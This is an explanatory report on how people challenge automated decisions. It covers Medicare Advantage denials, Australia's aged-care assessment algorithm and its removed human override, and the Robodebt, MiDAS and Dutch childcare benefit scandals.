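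The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. But in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, the plaintiffs allege that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a claim by the news site STAT that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is true, the target would have made the projections look accurate, because the recorded stays would have closely matched them.

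The company denies the allegations. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That order did not settle whether the allegations are true, and *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still disputing which defenses the company could raise.

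### Making appeals harder

Institutions that receive many appeals may want to discourage weak ones. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to do this in a randomized experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community of over 29 million users. Its volunteer moderators can ban people from posting, and they decide the appeals themselves.

For four months in 2022, about half of the people who appealed followed the usual process and only sent a message. The others also had to fill in a form before moderators saw their appeal. They had to name the rule they had broken, describe their behavior, say what they might do differently, and choose which of five comments the community should allow. People who finished the form typically took about five minutes.

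| | Usual process | Form required |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read but granted almost as many. Only 9% of people whose first message was abusive finished the form, compared with 33% of the rest. Atreja and colleagues also trained a model on earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed, and people with higher predicted chances of success were more likely to finish the form.

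This is good evidence that a short form can reduce moderators' work, but weaker evidence that it harms no one who deserves to win an appeal. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be due to chance, but with so few successful appeals, the data are also consistent with a true loss of up to about half of them. The form also gave moderators more information, so they may have granted some appeals they would otherwise have refused. That could hide a loss of good appeals from people who gave up. Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic data, and they acknowledge that the English-language form may have deterred people whose first language isn't English.

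Lifting a ban also differs from correcting an error. The moderators wanted to know whether people had reflected on their behavior and understood the rules, so a successful appeal often gave someone a second chance without showing that the ban was wrong. A patient whose insurer wrongly denies treatment has no misconduct to reflect on and may be too ill to fill in forms.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

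A bank may tell an applicant that it refused her loan because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that this explanation does not let her contest the decision, because she still cannot check the bank's data, test whether different data would change the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. Even with that evidence, her challenge can fail if nobody is responsible for hearing it, if the reviewers have no clear standards, or if winning does not lead to a correction.

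Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. The people challenging the decision succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had not. Stewart attributes much of this difference to selection, since strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain evidence. The coding may also contribute, because a case counted as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier when the system has an obvious fault. In all six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access but lost because US law protects platforms from liability.

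Freiesleben and colleagues agree that explanations are not enough, but for a different reason. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This looks like a mistake in the model, but it may affect only people slightly different from her, and her own refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove, for three common explanation methods, that when a person's correct intuition about how the model should behave conflicts with an explanation, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases.

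They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Two are wrong data and overruling evidence, as in the loan examples above. The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank could have built 100 equally accurate and equally defensible models from the same data, and 70 of them would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so if the bank chose its model arbitrarily, it had at least a 30% chance of choosing one that was wrong in her case. This is a good reason to review her application again, but it seems a weak reason to approve it, since most of the models would still refuse.

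Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. Under it, a person needs only enough information to show a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review, and the reviewers decide whether to reverse the decision. One explanation can be enough. An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has grounds for a review, even if race was not the main reason for her rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside and consider only whether a decision is correct by the institution's own standards. Their three kinds of evidence would therefore not cover a model that used race to make accurate predictions.

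Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the institution wants to correct its mistakes, and they leave conflicts of interest for future work, whereas Huang and Grote assume that the institution may prefer to hide its mistakes. Many explanations of the same decision can be true at once, so a company could tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have got him the job without mentioning that being white would have too.

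Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose their own questions and test the model with altered versions of their data. The number of tests has to be limited, because someone with unlimited queries may be able to copy the model or infer private information about others. Protected features can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman who would have succeeded only if she had been both white and a man, so testing each feature separately would miss the problem. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,023 combinations to test.

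Stewart makes a similar proposal and expects it to let people gather evidence without hiring a lawyer, at least where the stakes are moderate. Huang and Grote are less optimistic, because people may not know what to test. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. He might not have realized that his condition was relevant to the test. They suggest that trained case workers could help people choose their questions. Errors in the data are simpler to fix. The institution can show people the data it used and let them correct it, a solution that Freiesleben and colleagues also support.

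### What job seekers value

If appeals were valuable only because they correct errors, people should care about them more when a system makes more errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 US job seekers. Each participant made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems, whose features the researchers varied at random. The table gives the average effect of each feature on the chance that a participant chose the system.

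| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants, then a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
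| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejects 10%. But participants placed nearly the same value on an appeal at both rates, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. Participants also liked human involvement almost as much when the human would never see the people the AI had screened out, and so could not reverse the AI's wrongful rejections.

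Wang and colleagues suggest that people value appeals partly as a sign of respect. Abiri (2026) argues similarly in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people judge authority by whether they can challenge it as well as by its results. But the experiment cannot rule out other explanations, such as that participants may have doubted appeals would work well in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals in them took no time or effort.

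These preferences are a reason to offer appeals, but they do not show which safeguards correct the most errors. Participants gave the least weight to an audit of the whole system, although an audit can reveal errors that affect people who never appeal.

### Delay, unequal resources and gaming

A patient who wins an appeal may still have waited too long for treatment. Automatic review can help because nobody has to request it. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully. According to KFF, this may be one reason the largest insurers reverse 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but only 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace,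 which have no automatic outside review.

However, the automatic review begins only after a first appeal, so it does not reach the nearly nine in ten denials that nobody appeals. In the example with 10,000 refusals, reviewing all of them would correct 800 errors instead of 40 if reviewers still caught 80% of the errors, but they would have to read 10,000 cases instead of 140. An institution that cannot review every case could review the refusals that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

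Appeals also favor people with time, money and relevant knowledge. Huang and Grote propose case workers, who would reduce this advantage, but do not try to estimate the cost. This help could even widen the gap in appeal rates if the people who already appeal most use it first, so an institution would need to offer it first to those who appeal least.

In a representative complaint, an organization or public agency challenges a decision on behalf of many people at once, and can find patterns that no individual could see. Stewart describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined results across many applicants and found that iTutorGroup's hiring software was filtering out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000. If 400 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example have the same cause, one successful complaint could correct all 400, provided the institution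 reopens the old cases as well as changing the system. Abiri likewise calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

The information people need for an appeal can also help them game the system, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people are better placed to do this. The risk is smaller when an appeal depends on facts the institution can verify, such as a job contract or a medical record. Forms like the one on r/pics may deter insincere appeals, but they also reduce the evidence that appeals provide about the system.

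An institution can have a generous appeals process and still profit from wrongful refusals. Suppose an insurer saves $1,000 each time it wrongly refuses a claim. If it makes 1,000 such refusals and reverses 40 on appeal, it keeps $960,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. To remove that incentive, a regulator would have to make the insurer pay for the wrongful refusals that nobody appeals, for example with a penalty based on the error rate in a random sample.

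## What happened when Australia's aged-care assessors lost the power to override the algorithm?

An official who can override an automated decision may be able to correct it before the affected person has to appeal. Australia's aged-care assessors can no longer do this for ongoing home care. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set how much government-funded help an older person receives through the Support at Home program, and the assessor who met the person must accept the result.

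### From answers to a funding level

A trained assessor visits or calls the older person, asks about health, mobility and living circumstances, and enters the answers into the tool. Where necessary, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as scales for incontinence or depression. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe an algorithm with three layers:

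1. what the person is able to do
2. how well existing help meets the person's needs
3. "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help

The output is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate program for people with simpler needs, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither. A second algorithm assigns people who qualify for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait.

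The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. These equations multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because equations like these are easy to follow but can't be checked without the weights. The department published more about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the material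 to reproduce a result.

### What the 2023 trial was for

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial, mainly to gather data for refining the classification system, and collected 22,002 assessments. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support someone with a given set of answers would need. The algorithm therefore imitates expert opinion. Open Forum adds that no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

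The 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied the data, but it did not test the decisions that the finished algorithm would make. This helps explain how the department can cite 22,000 live trials in the tool's defense when a Senate hearing learned that nobody had trialed the algorithm before its rollout.

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department. It considered whether the data were complete, reliable and representative, but did not examine the model built from them. It mainly assessed whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. It wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also urged the department to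 validate the data further and not rely on Taylor Fry's opinion alone.

The review shows that the trial, though large, collected little data on some of its assessment scales. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive needs. Sparse data could cause this, but the trial figures do not show that it did.

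Open Forum also warns that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound. If each had a 5% chance of giving a misleading result, the chance that at least one of the 11 would do so is 43%. But assessors use only the instruments a person needs, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out when scores are added. The risk is greatest for people close to the boundary between two levels, where a single wrong score can change the result.

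### How the override shrank

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had promised assessors an override in early guidance. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it came before the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the tool's results became binding.

In October 2025, the department prepared a new edition of its assessment manual. The software kept its override function, but assessors could use it only to recommend

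- short-term care, such as restorative, transition or end-of-life care
- residential care, if they were not also recommending ongoing home support.

Assessors could not override the algorithm to move someone from level 3 of Support at Home to level 4, for example. In its prepared answers, the department made no exception for First Nations people but advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate instruments.

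The department gave a legal reason for the change. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes each decision but must follow the Rules, which the department read as allowing only the ongoing level the tool produced. The override button remained, but assessors had no authority to use it. Anyone who did had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organizations that employ the assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. But these organizations share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so they have a strong reason to discourage overrides.

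Two remedies remained under the October guidance. A delegate could ask the department to correct a mistake in an assessment within 42 days of the decision, and the older person could request a review within 28 days of receiving it. The government changed the correction process in June 2026, but HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) considered the change inadequate.

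### Requests for review

Older people and their supporters made 989 requests for review after November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. If the count runs to early June, the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Liao gives these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalized by then:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalized requests |
|---|---|---|
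| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not stated | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 cases in which reviewers either upheld or changed the original result, they changed it in 132, or 59%. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, this share is not an error rate, because the cases are selected. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, Ageing Australia, an association of care providers, has collected over 150 examples of incorrect results, which are also selected cases.

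Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, Aged Care Insite reported. At most about 0.4% of these therefore led to a review request. The review figures are compatible with very different error rates. If 5% of the results were wrong, there were 12,500 errors, and the 132 changed decisions corrected about 1% of them. If only 0.1% were wrong, there were 250 errors, and reviews corrected about half.

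The reviews may also miss a class of errors. If reviewers must apply the same Rules as everyone else, as the department's reading suggests, they can correct a false answer but cannot raise someone's level on the grounds that the formula suits that person badly, even when there is overruling evidence that the tool has no question for. A decision they affirmed may therefore have followed the Rules and still given the person too little care.

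### The government's case

The main argument for a binding result is fairness. Two assessors might recommend different levels for people with the same needs, whereas a formula treats the same answers the same way. The department says a standard method distributes limited funding more consistently and equitably. Rae said at a press conference on 20 August 2026 that the new system had also reduced waits for assessments and improved accuracy (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). In October 2025, before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

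Consistency is a benefit, but a formula can also repeat the same error across assessments. The tool still leaves some inconsistency, because assessors use clinical judgment, which the department emphasizes, to decide which instruments to use and how to record what they see. If two assessors describe the same person differently, the algorithm can assign different funding.

The claim about accuracy is harder to accept because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, and Open Forum reports no known studies comparing such assessments with later outcomes. Without such evidence, neither the government nor its critics can say how accurate the tool is.

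Mark Butler, the health minister, has pointed out that the Royal Commission into Aged Care recommended the assessment system. According to Taylor Fry's summary, the commission recommended replacing two existing assessment programs with a single process. Either a human or an algorithm could make the final decision in a single process, so this recommendation does not by itself justify removing the override.

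The budget argument is more persuasive, at least against an override that lets assessors raise levels but not lower them. Such an override would increase costs, and with a fixed budget some other people would wait longer or get less. Confident assessors might also get more for their clients than cautious ones. The department could limit these effects by checking a random sample of overrides or setting aside money for them. It would still have to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate to correct errors that only the assessor can see.

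### Inquiries, a bill and exceptions

The Senate referred Support at Home to an inquiry on 4 November 2025, three days after the tool's results became binding, according to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*. None of the specific terms of reference mentions the algorithm, but complaints about it soon became a large part of the debate. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reported that two commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed problems that were undermining the program's aim of helping people stay at home, including flaws in the tool, long waits,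 co-payments and rising prices.

Some of the strongest complaints concern priority, not funding. HelloCare describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that followed from the algorithm's result. Earlier care may not have saved him, but his case shows the risk of assigning someone too low a priority. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can worsen quickly, because the tool had repeatedly failed to identify urgent cases. The pathway helps everyone with that diagnosis, but not people with other, equally urgent illnesses, whose priority an assessor could correct with an override.

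On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens, the opposition Coalition and independent senator David Pocock sponsored it. Aged Care Insite reports that a qualified assessor could overturn a result if they believed the tool had "under-identified" someone's needs or priority. Liao adds that decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and that people assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. Without that last provision, the override would help only future applicants. The bill must still pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

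The government instead created an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information entered into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but asked for clearer appeal rights and a way to account for needs that change after the assessment.

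On 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. The department had not complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued people for welfare debts many of them did not owe. Under the first, agencies that automate decisions should tell people in plain language how the process works and how to seek a review, and should open their algorithms and the rules behind them to outside scrutiny. The second proposed an oversight body with the power to audit such systems. The Ombudsman also recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process.

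The Senate committee's interim report followed in late November. The committee wants clinicians to be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee found that flawed scoring delays care and forces people into hospitals or residential care too early. Older people enter hospital for many reasons, so measuring that effect would require comparing similar people at different levels. The Yesil Science article also sensibly notes that an override would not repair the scoring itself.

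The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to be published in the first half of 2027. Similar methods may also spread to disability support. As of April 2026, the National Disability Insurance Scheme was moving toward computer-guided planning tools that would generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, according to The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care*.

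### Could the tool become self-reinforcing?

The IAT is a fixed rule that does not retrain itself, so its errors persist without growing, like the missing night care in the first section's benefits formula. A feedback loop could still form through either the tool's decisions, which can change some of its later inputs, or the department's planned revisions to the algorithm.

The second layer, which considers how well existing help meets a person's needs, could either correct an error or entrench it. Suppose a woman needs 14 hours of help a week and gets funding for 8. If nobody provides the other 6, the next assessment should record unmet needs, and her level may rise. This is negative feedback, but it works only after she has gone without help, perhaps for months. If her daughter gives up paid work to provide the 6 hours, the next assessor may record that the woman's needs are met, and her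 level will stay too low. The outcome depends on how the algorithm counts help from relatives and on whether she is reassessed at all.

The department's plan to "monitor algorithm outcomes" could detect errors or conceal them. If the department measures how much funded care people use, it will underestimate need, because the woman funded for 8 hours cannot use more than 8 funded hours. Falls, hospital admissions and moves into residential care would be more informative, because the tool does not cap them.

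Recalibration could also preserve an error. The department says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm. Those assessments took place before the results became binding, so the revision did not rely on levels that assessors had been forced to accept, but a future revision might. Suppose the algorithm assigns level 4 to a certain kind of person who should get level 5. If assessors could override the result and did so in 30 of 100 such cases, the records would contain 30 disagreements, each with a reason. Without the override, the records would show all 100 people at level 4. An algorithm fitted to those approved levels would assign level 4 again and match the records perfectly. In the notation of the first section, g equals 1, so the error survives recalibration without growing. Removing the override therefore took away a way for the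 department to correct the algorithm, as well as a remedy for individuals.

Two inexpensive checks could replace that channel. Before seeing the algorithm's answer, assessors could record the level they would choose, even if their choice had no effect. Experts could also reassess a random sample of people without knowing the original result. A consistent gap between these judgments and the algorithm's for one kind of person would be a good reason to investigate. Disagreement would not prove that the algorithm was wrong, since experts also disagree with one another.

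An error could grow if assessors began adjusting their answers to get the level they thought was right. Suppose the budget covers a certain level for 200 of every 1,000 people, and 200 reach the threshold of 70 points. If some assessors add five points for clients they believe the formula underrates, more than 200 will qualify, and the department might raise the threshold to stay within budget. Clients of the assessors who answered literally would then lose out, which would give those assessors a reason to add points too. This loop is hypothetical, and each round would require the department to change the threshold. But the inflated answers would also hide the original fault, because the records would show people with severe needs getting high levels, as intended.

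## How were earlier harmful systems stopped, and why did it take so long?

Australia's aged-care tool is still disputed, but three older systems have already gone from first warnings to compensation. Robodebt, also in Australia, issued demands for repayment of welfare benefits. MiDAS, in the US state of Michigan, issued fraud accusations against unemployed people. The Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to help decide which parents' childcare benefits to investigate.

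| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 |
| Early evidence of error | Government lawyers' advice in late 2014 | Appeals, which the state auditor tallied in February 2016 | National ombudsman's report in August 2017 |
| Individuals win | Tribunal rulings from 2016 | Nearly all appeals | Ruling by the highest administrative court in October 2019 |
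| Halt | November 2019 | August 2015 | The same ruling, for the harshest repayment rule |
| Repair | Refunds from 2020, compensation until 2028 | Case reviews, then a settlement in 2022 | €30,000 per family, promised in December 2020 |

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian welfare benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the year's wages by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If this figure was higher than what the person had reported, the welfare department suspected an overpayment.

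Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
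| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not checked | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt comes to $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual jobs or work for only part of the year. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) wrote that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

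The department asked people to explain the difference. If they did not provide enough evidence, it raised a debt, which it could take out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. This reversed the usual burden of proof. The scheme covered financial years back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging their income could not identify them or establish how much they owed. Robodebt was a fixed rule that did not learn from its output, but it still made missing evidence look like confirmation of a debt, because people who ignored the letter or had lost their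 payslips were recorded as debtors.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while the proposal was being prepared. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

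### Rulings that changed nothing

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. According to the Royal Commission's count, reported in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, in 431 cases from 2016 on the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five rulings explaining why the debts had no legal basis, but the scheme lasted another 32 months.

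Part of the reason is that few people got a tribunal decision. The 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people with an averaged debt. The rulings also had no effect beyond the individual cases. The department could have appealed to a court or changed its policy, but it did neither. "They just pretended the decisions weren't happening," said Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the Royal Commission. Shorten was criticizing political opponents, but the Federal Court of Australia also found that the government had continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions and legal advice against it.

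Carney testified that the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake (*Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, The New Daily, 2023). An appeal would have made his rulings public. He told ABC News (2023) that losing an appeal could have halted the scheme, and that only "a few hundred people" might have suffered if the department had acted on his decisions. That figure is probably too low, since the scheme had been running for more than a year by his first ruling and had already attracted public criticism. But acting on that ruling would have spared everyone who received an averaged debt afterwards.

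The rulings did not reliably reach the right people inside the department either. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023).

The department avoided a court judgment by giving in. Madeleine Masterton, from Melbourne, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March 2019, a government solicitor advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning, and the department dropped the debt, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Masterton no longer had to pay, but without a judgment everyone else's debts stood. An agency that cancels a debt whenever someone seriously challenges it can keep a faulty system running for a long time, because no court rules on the system.

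Outside oversight also failed to stop the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Royal Commission had earlier concluded that this official kept quiet about the 2014 legal advice at a meeting and knew that the explanation later sent with the advice was false.

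The prospect of a court judgment finally stopped Robodebt. Deanna Amato brought a test case in 2019 that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful, according to the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy. That September, the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, concluded that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November.

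### Repair and the Royal Commission

In May 2020, the government promised to refund payments on debts calculated by averaging income, and the welfare agency then reduced the outstanding debts to zero, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* records. A class action secured another A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a new one, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payment. The new settlement covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.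 The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Those on automated decisions include the two that the Ombudsman later found Australia's aged-care department had not followed, on ways to seek review, published algorithms and independent audits. Several others deal with the gap between winning a case and changing the system:

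- The welfare agency should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials.
- The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level rulings on social security.
- Officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

These measures would make it harder for an agency to overlook a ruling or hide it from the public. But none of the recommendations specifies how many adverse rulings should halt a system, so an agency could follow them all, read every ruling and still keep using the system.

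The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Parliament has been slower to act on automated decisions. In March 2026, Chaney was still calling for a law to govern them (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made much the same mistake as Robodebt, but averaged wages over a quarter instead of a year. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging made it look as if that person had earned $600 every week, including the weeks on benefits. Michigan treated such results as fraud.

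Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Three official checks of its accuracy produced very different figures:

| Check | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State auditor, February 2016 | Findings that people appealed | 8% upheld |
| State review, reported in December 2016 | Some of the flagged cases | 93% wrong |
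| Agency's own review, May 2017 | 14,454 of about 28,000 cases | 47.5% overturned |

The first figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which presents it as a 92% error rate. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, the figure does not measure the error rate of the whole system.

The last figure, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), also depends on who had the burden of proof. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had since prohibited the practice, so the agency dropped these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers failed to do. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not prove fraud, and some of those people may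 have broken the rules. Under MiDAS, missing evidence had counted against the claimant.

Appeals did little to stop this, although nearly all of them succeeded. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. As in Australia, a successful appeal ended only one case, and the formula stayed in use.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and assigned them to trained staff. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, credit legal challenges with ending the system. The three checks in the table all came after the halt, so they cannot have caused it, though they helped with the repair. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan, and in 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose money it had wrongly taken. Michigan stopped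 the most harmful function of MiDAS without switching off the software, which continued to handle unemployment claims. The agency was still preparing to replace it after the settlement.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without it received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) concludes that discrimination was central to the design from the start. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, reports that the State Auditor Service and the Data Protection Authority found that a self-learning algorithm used foreign nationality as a risk factor to select people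 for investigation.

Whether the model learned from its own selections is a separate question. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a self-learning algorithm as one that learns from experience and changes how it works without a programmer specifying how, and it also uses the phrase "discriminatory loop". But a model can learn without amplifying its own errors, depending on how its developers account for people who were never investigated.

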